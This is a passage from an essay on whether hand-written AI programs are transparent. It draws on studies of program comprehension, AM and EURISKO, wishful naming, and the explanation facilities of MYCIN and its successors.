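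Evidence from open-source software suggests that this is too strong. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The core developers had abandoned 315 of them, and new developers had taken over and revived 128 of those, about two in five. The new developers said their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. However, many of them already used the software, so they did not start from the code alone, and most such projects are far smaller than an AGI would be.

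Naur's second case also counts against Weizenbaum's view, because a small group did understand 200,000 lines of code well enough to find faults in them. If Naur is right, some people can understand a large hand-written program, but their understanding is available only while they stay with it. Anyone relying on the program's transparency would have to keep those people or train successors before they left.

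### Whether good modular design prevents the problem

Someone could reply that Minsky and Weizenbaum were describing badly built programs. David Parnas argued in 1972 that each module of a program should hide one decision that is likely to change, such as how the program stores its data. Programmers can then revise that decision without changing the other modules, and nobody needs to understand the whole program at once.

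Dividing a program into separate parts helps, as the epidemic simulator with its parts for infection and travel shows. But such a division protects a program best against changes its designers expected. If researchers later want passengers to infect each other on long flights, the travel part will need a theory of disease too, and the transport specialist can no longer check it alone. Rosenberg observed that programmers often leave places in the code for later extensions, but can foresee only some of what they will need. Naur added that every piece of flexibility takes work to design, build and test, and may never be useful.

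Naur's compiler is also an awkward case for this reply, because it began with a powerful structure and thorough documentation. Later programmers did not see how to use that structure, and their changes spoiled it. Naur found a hint of the same problem in Oskarsson's study of changes to AXE, a telephone exchange system with 500 programmers. Oskarsson examined how far each change stayed within particular modules, and reported that some decisions "were implemented in the wrong block". A defender of modular design can fairly say that these programmers failed to follow the design, but a program that is clear only if everyone follows its design needs people who understand that design for as long as it is in use.

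Keeping programs simple is another way to keep them clear, but it would rule out the chess engine Stockfish, and certainly AGI. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of structured programming, reportedly spent an hour at MIT explaining how to verify a three-line program. When a student asked how this would apply to a chess program, Dijkstra answered that one should never write such complicated programs.

### Experiments with small models

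Psychological experiments can test more carefully what people can follow, but only with very small models. Lage and colleagues used rule sets of at most ten lines and found no clear effect of length on accuracy.

Johan Huysmans and colleagues found a stronger effect of size in a 2011 paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. They gave 51 students models in several formats and asked them to classify cases and answer questions about the models. The students took longer, made more mistakes and felt less confident with larger models. Format also mattered, and the students did best with decision tables, which set out every combination of conditions in a grid.

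Rok Piltaver and colleagues distinguished the size of a model from the length of the path through it. For *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), they collected answers from 69 people to 98 questions about decision trees. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was how far down the tree a person had to go to answer it. This fits Lipton's point about large trees with short paths. Short paths make a single case easier to trace, but predicting how a change will affect all cases means looking at many paths.

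*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, directly tested how well people could predict a model's output. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online guessed the prices that a simple formula would predict for New York apartments. The formula used either two features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants could see how much weight it gave each feature, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula's weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights seemed to do worse than people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned that comparison and the difference may be due to chance.

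Seeing the formula did not help people catch its mistakes either. The formula priced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct for this. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them. The formula had only eight weights, but the participants had just a few minutes' practice and no professional reason to care about the answer.

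None of these experiments used a model close to the size of R1, let alone Cyc. They also left out most of what made R1 hard to follow, since participants could see the whole model and no rule changed the facts that the next rule used. The results therefore probably understate the difficulty for a newcomer, but they may overstate it for an expert, who can learn a system over several years. Better evidence about systems with thousands of rules has to come from the people who maintained them.

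A rough calculation shows how much expertise could matter. Lage's participants took about a second longer for each extra line. Suppose a newcomer checked each of R1's 666 rules in a second, which is optimistic because many of them were much longer than a line. R1 fired about 800 rules for an order, so working out its behaviour by hand would take 800 × 666 seconds, or about 148 hours. But on average only three rules could fire after any given one, so someone who always knew which three to check would need only 800 × 3 seconds, or 40 minutes. An engineer who had worked on R1 for years might know, for many of the rules, which ones could fire next, but R1's text did not list them.

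## Whether the names in a program show what it does

A newcomer to R1 would not know which three rules to check at each step, but would recognise most of the words in them. Programmers use names like "power supply" and "slot" rather than x17 and x18, so a rule can look familiar before the reader knows what it does. The computer does not use the English meanings of these names. In the cabinet example, the "second-disk rule" was named for what the engineer intended, but it also fired for orders with only one disk because its conditions did not require a second. Sceptics suspect that much of the apparent clarity of hand-written AI comes from names like this one.

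### A procedure called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) made the classic complaint about names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). He suggested calling the loop G0034, the sort of name a Lisp system generates for a new symbol. The researcher could then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

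One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s. It solved puzzles by finding a difference between the current state and the goal and choosing a step to reduce it. McDermott thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. Both names fit the same code, but someone who knows only the original name might expect the program to help with a lawsuit. From McDermott's name, they could guess correctly that somebody must first turn the problem into a network of states.

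McDermott also spent three pages on the phrase "is a", according to Jocelyn Paine's 2009 blog post on the paper. Suppose a programmer enters "Rex is-a spaniel" and "spaniel is-a breed". A procedure that follows a chain of is-a links will produce the false conclusion that Rex is a breed, because the first link puts an individual into a class, while the second describes the class itself. Both entries are true as English sentences, so a reader can find the mistake only by looking at the procedure that uses them.

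Paine notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes the paper describes. The work itself may tempt programmers to make them. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a 1997 passage in which Phil Agre, another AI researcher, wrote that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". Agre did not think this was conscious deception, but a programmer who can tell a good story about a program's plans and goals may easily mistake the story for an explanation.

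The complaint is strongest against names for mental abilities, because there is no agreed test for whether a piece of code understands anything. Most of R1's names stood for parts of a computer, so a technician could check, for example, whether a slot was really free.

### The sprinkler network under other names

John Wentworth applied much the same test to ordinary nouns in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small network in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Wentworth replaced the labels with random strings and pointed out that the model had the same content as before. The same mathematics could also describe how well he slept. The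 random names here are invented, but the other two columns are his:

| Sprinkler version | Random names | Sleep version |
|---|---|---|
| Season | G0211 | Season |
| Sprinkler | G0212 | Room temperature |
| Rain | G0213 | Exercise |
| Wet sidewalk | G0214 | Sleep quality |
| Slippery sidewalk | G0215 | Next day's productivity |

The model contains nothing about water or sleep, so renaming its variables does not change its results. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days, the sprinkler runs on 50 per cent, the two are independent, and either one always wets the sidewalk. The sidewalk is then wet on 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of days. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should put the chance of rain at 0.3/0.65, or about 46 per cent. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. With the same numbers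 in the sleep version, a good night's sleep makes it about 46 per cent likely that the sleeper exercised, and learning that the room was cool brings this back to 30 per cent.

Wentworth took interpretability to mean connecting a system's internal quantities to things in the world. If researchers find a part of a neural network that responds reliably to trees, they have interpreted that part. To interpret a quantity labelled "tree" in the same way, they would have to remove the label and work out from the rest of the model what that quantity tracks. He thought people were no better at this for logical and probabilistic models than for neural networks. He suggested it was lucky that deep learning was winning, since nobody could mistake its unlabelled parts for parts they understood.

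In the discussion that followed, Wentworth extended the argument to large hand-written programs. Their variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, he wrote, and many common bugs are examples of this. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a bug of this kind in 1999. One program on the ground reported the push from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the program that received the figures treated them as newton-seconds and so underestimated each push by a factor of about 4.45. Someone who read only one of the two programs would not have found the mistake, even if the number had a sensible name.

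### What remains when the names go

Several people replied that labels in a hand-written system are informative because engineers decide how each symbol gets its value. "Season" might come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, so anyone who doubts a label can trace its value to the source. Training can break this connection. If the sensor is sometimes faulty, a trained network may learn to override it using other evidence, which could make the network more accurate but would make it harder to say what its "sprinkler" value depends on.

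This is a good answer for quantities that a program reads directly from the world, but a weaker one for those it calculates after many steps, such as how promising a line of research is, since no sensor measures that.

Xuan distinguished a model's structure from its labels, and argued that some of the clarity also survives without names. A reader of the relabelled network can still see that G0212 and G0213 are alternative causes of G0214, and can still work out the 46 and 30 per cent. Another participant pointed out that an engineer might recognise unlabelled code as a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The engineer could then replace it with a well-tested library version without knowing whether the signal was speech or an earthquake.

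Wentworth and a critic disagreed about whether a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels would be interpretable. The critic said it would be, though not robust, because anyone who reads the program can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth said he would call it uninterpretable, because anyone who took it to represent trees would be wrong. They agreed about what the program would do, but Wentworth was judging the code together with its name, while the critic was judging only the code. The critic's standard seems more useful for safety, because a person who can foresee the failure in autumn has the knowledge that matters, whatever the program is called. But it applies only to people who read the code instead of relying on the name, and nobody can do that for every procedure in a program with thousands of them.

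Someone else argued that human labelling mistakes are easier to fix than labels from an opaque process. The Mars Climate Orbiter supports this, since the repair was a single multiplication once investigators had found the mismatch, although they found it only after the spacecraft was lost. Wentworth accepted that the drift is much worse in a computer-generated system than in a hand-written one of the same size, which leaves hand-written code with a real advantage. A later reviewer of his post thought its title was too strong, partly because a structured model might need far fewer unlabelled parameters, and preferred the claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

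### The program that discovered "Numbers"

These arguments used toy models, but AI researchers had already argued over the same question about a large and famous program, AM. Douglas Lenat, who later led the Cyc project, wrote it for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM searched for interesting mathematics. It began with about 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and ways of combining them, and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding new concepts and judging their worth. Each concept had up to 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations. AM kept a prioritised list of tasks, such as finding examples of a given concept. It took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it, which often added new tasks to the list.

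Ken Haase, then at MIT, partly rebuilt AM to find out why it worked, and he explains some of its heuristics in *Discovery Systems* (1987). When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic made the overlap into a new concept. AM arrived at the primes this way, after finding that some numbers, though not most, have exactly two divisors. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. When AM restricted addition to primes, the results led it to propose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

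AM started without numbers and arrived at them by changing a short Lisp procedure that Lenat had supplied. The procedure tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. AM loosened the test by dropping the comparison of items. The new version checked only whether both lists ran out at the same point, so any two lists of the same length passed.

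A procedure called CANONIZE then took over. According to Lenat's description, it accepts a loose test P₁ and a stricter test P₂, and looks for a function f such that

P₁(x, y) holds exactly when P₂(f(x), f(y)) holds.

Here P₁ was "same length", P₂ was "equal", and CANONIZE produced a function that replaces every item in a list with the letter T. The list (apple, pear, plum) becomes (T, T, T), and two lists have the same length exactly when their rows of Ts are equal. AM now had a concept that Haase calls "bags of Ts" and Lenat named "Numbers". Joining (T, T) and (T, T, T) gives five Ts, so joining bags became addition.

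Haase found that CANONIZE did much less than Lenat described. It recognised only a handful of loose tests, those that result from simple changes to lists, such as adding, deleting or reordering items. In clock arithmetic, for example, 3 and 15 count as the same because they leave the same remainder when divided by 12. By Lenat's description, CANONIZE should take "same remainder" and "equal" and produce the function that replaces each number with its remainder. Haase's account implies that the real procedure could not do this, because it could do nothing with the bags of Ts it had just made. AM used CANONIZE only once, for the step to numbers.

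Haase also thought that Lenat himself had connected the rows of Ts with the idea of number, by naming them. Haase conceded that this complaint could look merely philosophical. The bags do add up like whole numbers, and a mathematician would probably have recognised them even under the name G0034. "Numbers" therefore passes McDermott's test fairly well, at least for addition. CANONIZE fails it, because someone who studied the code without the name or description would not have guessed that it was meant to work for any pair of tests.

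### Ritchie and Hanna's questions

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna complained that the techniques in Lenat's program AM were obscure despite its impressive performance. They used AM to illustrate how researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory was in them. They compared Lenat's general account of how AM worked with its individual rules, which he had printed in English in an appendix to his thesis. The two did not fit together well, and Ritchie and Hanna had to guess how the code reconciled them.

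Lenat wrote in a draft reply that their guesses were right, and several of his answers show how far the English rules were from the code:

- He had printed 243 separate rules, but had often coded about three of them together as one lump. By that count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big.
- Some rules began with a condition like "After trying to…", which puzzled Ritchie and Hanna because a rule should not know what other rules have tried. Lenat explained that AM ran the gathered rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record that later rules could consult.
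- The rules for suggesting new tasks sat in one big list, which AM ran whenever its best remaining task had too low a priority. Lenat had moved these rules from place to place as the months went by.

An engineer who wanted to delete one of the 243 rules might therefore have found no separate piece of code for it. And a rule that looked self-contained could depend on which rules had run before it, as R1's rule for closing a subtask did.

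Lenat thought his critics' success in working out the answers showed that the thesis was not too sloppy. He strongly agreed with the moral of their paper, but wished they had dissected somebody else's program. He also insisted that AM's control procedure was just as he had reported it, and that only some of the rules were more complicated than they looked. That is a fair defence of the control procedure, but the rules contained nearly all of AM's knowledge of how to discover mathematics.

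Lenat also explained what he had meant by "hack", his word in the thesis for certain obscure parts of the rules. Readers had naturally taken these parts to be unimportant shortcuts. He now said that they contained knowledge about how to write and test tiny Lisp programs, and that this was a fundamental source of AM's power. McDermott had warned about names that exaggerate what a program does, but "hack" was just as misleading because it understated what these parts did.

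The dispute was mainly about Lenat's English descriptions, and part of it might have disappeared if he had published the code. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a commentary on the two programs, attributes several of later critics' misunderstandings to his informal pseudocode. But people who inspect a large program usually depend on descriptions like these, because few have time to read all the code.

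### Why AM worked

Lenat answered in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which he wrote with John Seely Brown. By then he had built EURISKO, a successor to AM that tried to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. He had expected this to be a simple extension of AM, but it was much harder. The difficulty led him to a new explanation of AM's success, which he also gave in *EURISKO* (1983). AM made its discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp. Many mathematical ideas take only a few lines of Lisp, so a small change to one, like dropping the comparison of items, often gives another meaningful idea. Heuristics took far more code, and a small change to one usually produced nothing useful.

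This appears in none of the 243 rules. Lenat had chosen every name in AM and written every rule, but by his and Brown's account, the reasons for its success became clearer only when he tried to extend it. He had begun AM as a project on getting computers to write programs and had published papers on that side of it in 1975. Even so, he misjudged what would happen when he applied the same method to heuristics, and reading his own rules had not helped him foresee it.

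The new explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it properly at the time. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote in 1987 that AM was a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because researchers had not done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Haase's partial reconstruction is the closest to such a study.

Such a study has since become easier. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a programmer known as White_Flame found the source code of both programs in November 2023, in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death that year. White_Flame found the code dense and often uncommented, and doubted that anyone would extend it without completely redesigning it. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version of that program that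 runs on a revived Lisp system.

AM is a harder case because its surviving files may not belong together. White_Flame warns in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of the main files is much newer than the others, and that the program may need an older version of that file to work. Stanford's library also holds a December 1975 printout, catalogued as *AM coding in Interlisp*, which could help establish what the program looked like before Lenat finished his thesis.

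Research on an even older program, the Logic Theorist, shows what a proper study would involve. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the program in 1956 to prove theorems in logic. For *Executable Archaeology* (March 2026), Jeff Shrager copied its code from a 1963 report and built an interpreter to run it. More than 99 per cent of the running code was original, and it proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried. He argues that published descriptions alone are not enough to understand in detail how early AI programs behaved. A follow-up of the same title (November 2026) also revived the 1956 version. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AM, so the best evidence about its rules still comes from Lenat's concessions and Haase's reconstruction.

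### Predicting from a name

A reader who saw the name "Numbers" in AM's output could correctly predict that two plus three would make five, but that prediction came from the reader's own knowledge of arithmetic and held only where AM's code agreed with it. The same reader might have expected AM to go on to clock arithmetic, and would have been wrong. Readers can use names to guess quickly what a program will do, but they can't tell how good the guess is without checking the code or running it.

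Names are more dependable for reading, as long as somebody has tied them to something outside the program and keeps them up to date. They also help with tracing, because a log with names like "slot" and "disk drive" is much easier to follow than one full of random strings. A log can even expose a bad name, because an engineer who sees the second-disk rule fire for an order with only one disk knows at once that something is wrong. A good name shows someone changing the program where to start editing, but not which other rules the edit will affect.

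## Whether a record of reasoning steps explains an answer

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, could turn the log of its reasoning into English while a doctor was using the program. Its developers thought doctors would not accept advice that the program could not explain. They later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. MYCIN's printed explanations became the best-known evidence that expert systems were transparent.

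### What MYCIN could print

MYCIN worked backwards from a question, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism from a blood culture, the program tried, one at a time, the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a rule depended on something still unknown, such as the organism's family, that became a new question with its own rules. When no rule could settle a question, the program asked the doctor.

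In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed Rule 37, separating the conditions already established from those still open. Tests had shown that the organism was a rod, that it was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and that it could grow with or without oxygen. The open condition was that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. If that was also true, there was strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program printed Rule 3, which used the organism's family to work out its identity.

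The HOW command went in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27. When asked about the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN drew these answers from a record of the run, which it stored as a tree of goals. The record showed whether each rule it tried had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. So a doctor could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. Only one rule could have suggested it, and that rule required a round organism.

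MYCIN also gave some help to people who wanted to change it. Shortliffe writes in *Details of the Consultation System* that it kept two lists for each kind of fact. One list contained the rules whose conditions mentioned that kind of fact, and the other contained the rules that could establish it. An engineer who changed a rule about oxygen could look up every rule that used its conclusion. To follow the effects further, the engineer had to repeat the search for each of those rules.

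MYCIN's explanations had two weaknesses as a record of the program. The explanation program could not read the procedure for choosing drugs, which was at first written in ordinary Lisp code. It also could not read the inference engine, so programmers had built their own knowledge of the engine into the explanation program. If someone had changed the engine without updating the explanation program, a doctor would have received a fluent account of how the engine used to work.

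### How the evidence added up

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it, so each carried a certainty factor, on the same scale from −1 to 1 that the program used for its facts. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combined them like this:

combined certainty = x + y(1 − x)

For factors of 0.5 and 0.9, this gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The second rule closes nine-tenths of the gap between 0.5 and 1. When one rule's conclusion was a condition of another, the program multiplied that conclusion's certainty by the second rule's factor. It generally treated a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unknown.

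In the consultation that Scott and colleagues describe, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. Three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. By the formula for combining certainties, the rules must have contributed certainties of about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42. The final list also included *Bacteroides* at 0.7, *Klebsiella* at 0.4 and five other organisms at 0.22 or below. These numbers add up to far more than 1, so they cannot be the probabilities of rival answers.

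MYCIN usually cut such a list at its largest gap and chose drugs for the organisms above the cut. Here the largest gap is between 0.7 and 0.4, so it would have treated for *E. coli* and *Bacteroides*. One more rule supporting *Klebsiella* with a factor of only 0.25 would have raised its score to 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55. The largest gap would then have been below *Klebsiella*, and the drugs would have had to cover three organisms. A doctor who had studied the trace for *E. coli* could not have foreseen this, because the position of the cut depended on the rest of the list.

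Changes to the engine could alter the result even when the rules stayed the same. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, describes a case in which eight or nine rules together support a conclusion at 0.999 and one rule opposes it at 0.8. The original engine subtracted the second figure from the first and got 0.199, just low enough for MYCIN to ignore the conclusion. From about 1977 it also divided the difference by 1 − 0.8, which gives 0.995.

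It was also hard to say what a single factor meant. Some factors came from published statistics, but most mixed probability with the harm of missing a disease. For example, the rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A doctor reading the rule could not tell how much of the factor reflected how common the organism was.

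MYCIN's builders disagreed about this. In 1976 emails reproduced in the chapter, they discussed the meningitis rules of Victor Yu, a physician who had given some rules factors as low as 0.05. Four such rules combine to 0.19, which is too low for the program to act on, but a fifth raises the total to 0.23, which is high enough. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that Yu might find some combinations of these rules nonsensical even if he agreed with each rule separately. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse.

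Heckerman (1992), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains why this difficulty goes beyond the choice of numbers. A logical rule holds however a person came to know its conditions, but an uncertain rule may not. "If the burglar alarm is ringing, there has probably been a burglary" is sensible when a neighbour phones to report the alarm. But if the owner hears a radio report of an earthquake and infers from it that the alarm is ringing, the same rule still raises the certainty of a burglary, although the earthquake would account for the alarm, as in the case of the sprinkler and the rain. A trace would show a reasonable rule firing on a true condition, and the conclusion would still be wrong.

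MYCIN's treatments did not depend much on the exact certainty factors. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so an error in the diagnosis often left the treatment unchanged. A doctor could therefore learn a good deal from a trace without worrying whether a factor should have been 0.6 or 0.7.

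### The blinded evaluation

The most famous test of MYCIN, published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979 as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had already used the same ten cases. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose these difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment that the patients had actually received.

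Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten recommendations for each case. The recommendations were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one came from a computer. They counted a recommendation as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the treatment | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases missing a treatable infection |
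|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80, which means little with ten cases, but the program performed at about their level. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, while the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

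This was a strong result for a hand-written program, but the judges saw MYCIN's prescriptions without its explanations. The study therefore did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the program or catch its mistakes.

### What a student could not learn from the rules

Clancey tested the explanations more directly when he tried to use them for teaching. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He expected this to be fairly simple, but found that the rules left out much of what a student needed. He reported this in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), which appeared in a journal in 1983 and, in edited form, as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

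His simplest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule accurately but had no record of the reason for it. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see when to break the rule, because stained teeth matter less than an infection that may kill the child. Someone who has only the rule can't tell how serious the harm from the drug would be.

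A rule about alcoholism shows how much else could be missing. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the rule gives evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2).

Only the fifth condition is the medical evidence the rule is about. Alcoholics are more likely to breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and their bodies are less able to fight infection. Neither fact is in the rule. The first three conditions restrict the rule to relevant cases and also control the order in which MYCIN investigates. Because the condition about meningitis comes first, MYCIN checks whether the patient has meningitis before it checks what kind.

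The fourth condition, on age, keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. If an engineer swapped it with the fifth, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but the program would start asking about alcoholism in five-year-olds. Nothing in the rule marks the different purposes of its five conditions, so a student could easily misread the age condition as a medical claim that alcoholism does not lead to these infections in teenagers.

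The order of MYCIN's rules usually had no medical purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A student watching a consultation could not tell which parts of the sequence of questions reflected a doctor's strategy and which reflected only the order in which the rules were entered.

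MYCIN followed an overall strategy that none of its rules stated. Clancey recovered it by drawing the rules as a tree and listing the order in which the program settled its goals. It first determined whether there was an infection, then what kind, and only later which bacteria the treatment should cover. The knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The trace accurately listed the rules that MYCIN had used and the facts that had satisfied them. A doctor could use it to find a wrong fact or a rule they disagreed with, and the developers had built it partly so that experts could correct faulty reasoning. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter from the project, reports that when the developers changed a rule, they also needed to run a library of old cases in overnight batches and look for advice that had got worse. They had hoped that experts could write new rules without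 looking at the rest of the knowledge base, but some needed to see similar rules first, and some needed to know how the engine would use the new one.

Clancey found it difficult to recover the missing reasons afterwards. Reorganising the rules took many hours with the doctors who had written them, which fits Naur's view that a program's text cannot hold everything its authors know. When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not say why the rules were correct.

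Clancey still saw value in the rules. They were easy to write, the program worked well, and writing medical knowledge down let people examine and improve it. His own study depended on being able to read every rule, and nobody could have studied the weights of a trained network that way.

### Programs that kept their reasons

To fix this, Clancey built a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored MYCIN's medical knowledge separately from the strategy for using it. The medical part arranged diseases in a hierarchy and labelled the connections between them, for example as common or unusual causes. The strategy consisted of general rules that mentioned no particular disease. One rule had the program pursue the common causes of whatever it was considering, and a later rule had it pursue the unusual ones.

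When NEOMYCIN was considering bacterial meningitis, this rule led it to look up the organisms labelled as unusual causes and investigate each in turn. Unlike MYCIN, the program could then explain its next question by saying that it had moved on from common causes to unusual ones. An engineer could also change the strategy in one place instead of editing the conditions of many rules. But some of the strategy was still implicit in the order of the general rules, which the program could not explain.

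Clancey also tried to supply the medical reasons. A separate program restated the conditions of 40 meningitis rules as steps in a typical infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies there. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed roughly the two facts about lungs and weakened defences. A reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining. Clancey saw no natural place to stop adding steps, because a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds.

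William Swartout's XPLAIN, built at MIT and described in a 1983 paper, wrote programs and recorded its reasons as it did so. It produced one that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous even slightly above the right dose. An earlier adviser could describe its steps in English but could not justify them. Swartout gave XPLAIN facts about the heart, including that both digitalis and high blood calcium make the heart muscle more likely to fire by itself, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. He also gave it general principles. One was that if a finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

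XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts, found that it applied to calcium, and wrote code to check the patient's calcium and adjust the dose. It stored each of these steps. If a doctor later asked why the program needed the calcium level, the system could go back through them and print the shared effect on the heart as the reason.

Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore extended the method in 1985 in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. It also stored definitions of terms and the trade-offs between ways of reaching a goal, so that a program could explain why it used one instead of another. They also meant the framework to help with maintenance. An engineer would revise a fact or principle and have the system write the code again, so the record would still match the program.

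That is an advantage over comments, which programmers can forget to update, but it lasts only until someone patches the finished code by hand. The method also requires people to state their principles precisely enough for a computer to write a program from them. Pharmacology provided such principles for digitalis, but the doctors who worked on MYCIN often had none.

A recorded reason can also be wrong. Medical students used to learn that low sugar in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat the sugar. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation, although it still helps students remember a correct rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he wrote that he now saw such justifications as records of why somebody had written a rule, not as evidence that the rule was correct. These records could help the next person interpret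 and improve it.

Better justifications did not make these programs much easier to predict. A doctor who understood why high calcium lowers the dose of digitalis would still have had to run the program, or do its arithmetic, to learn the dose for a patient with several abnormal results.

### Longer chains of inference

MYCIN's explanations were short partly because its chains of inference were short, and uncertainty helped keep them short. If every rule in a single chain has a certainty factor of 0.8, the certainty falls to about 0.21 after seven rules and about 0.17 after eight, which is too low for MYCIN to use the conclusion in another rule. Systems such as Cyc, whose arguments people can also print, have no such limit because they reason mainly with statements they treat as true.

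Even a short chain could be tedious to read. Scott and colleagues show MYCIN explaining that it had skipped Rule 112 because using it would have meant reasoning in a circle. The explanation took ten sentences, even though the circle involved only four rules.

As reasoning gets deeper, a complete explanation grows much faster than a single chain of rules. If every rule has three conditions and a separate rule establishes each of them, a conclusion two levels deep rests on 4 rules, one five levels deep on 121, and one ten levels deep on 29,524. In the ten-level case, a doctor who typed WHY repeatedly would see at most ten rules on the way from one question up to the main goal. To check the conclusion by typing HOW for every condition, they would have to read all 29,524. Real systems need fewer rules, because some conditions come straight from the user and the same intermediate conclusion often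 serves several rules.

A record of the rules that succeeded may not be enough for an engineer working on a system like XCON, where one rule can fire in place of another. The engineer may also need to know which rules did not fire and why. A program can print a summary instead of the full record, but somebody has to decide which steps to leave out, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot check whether the mistake is in the omitted steps.

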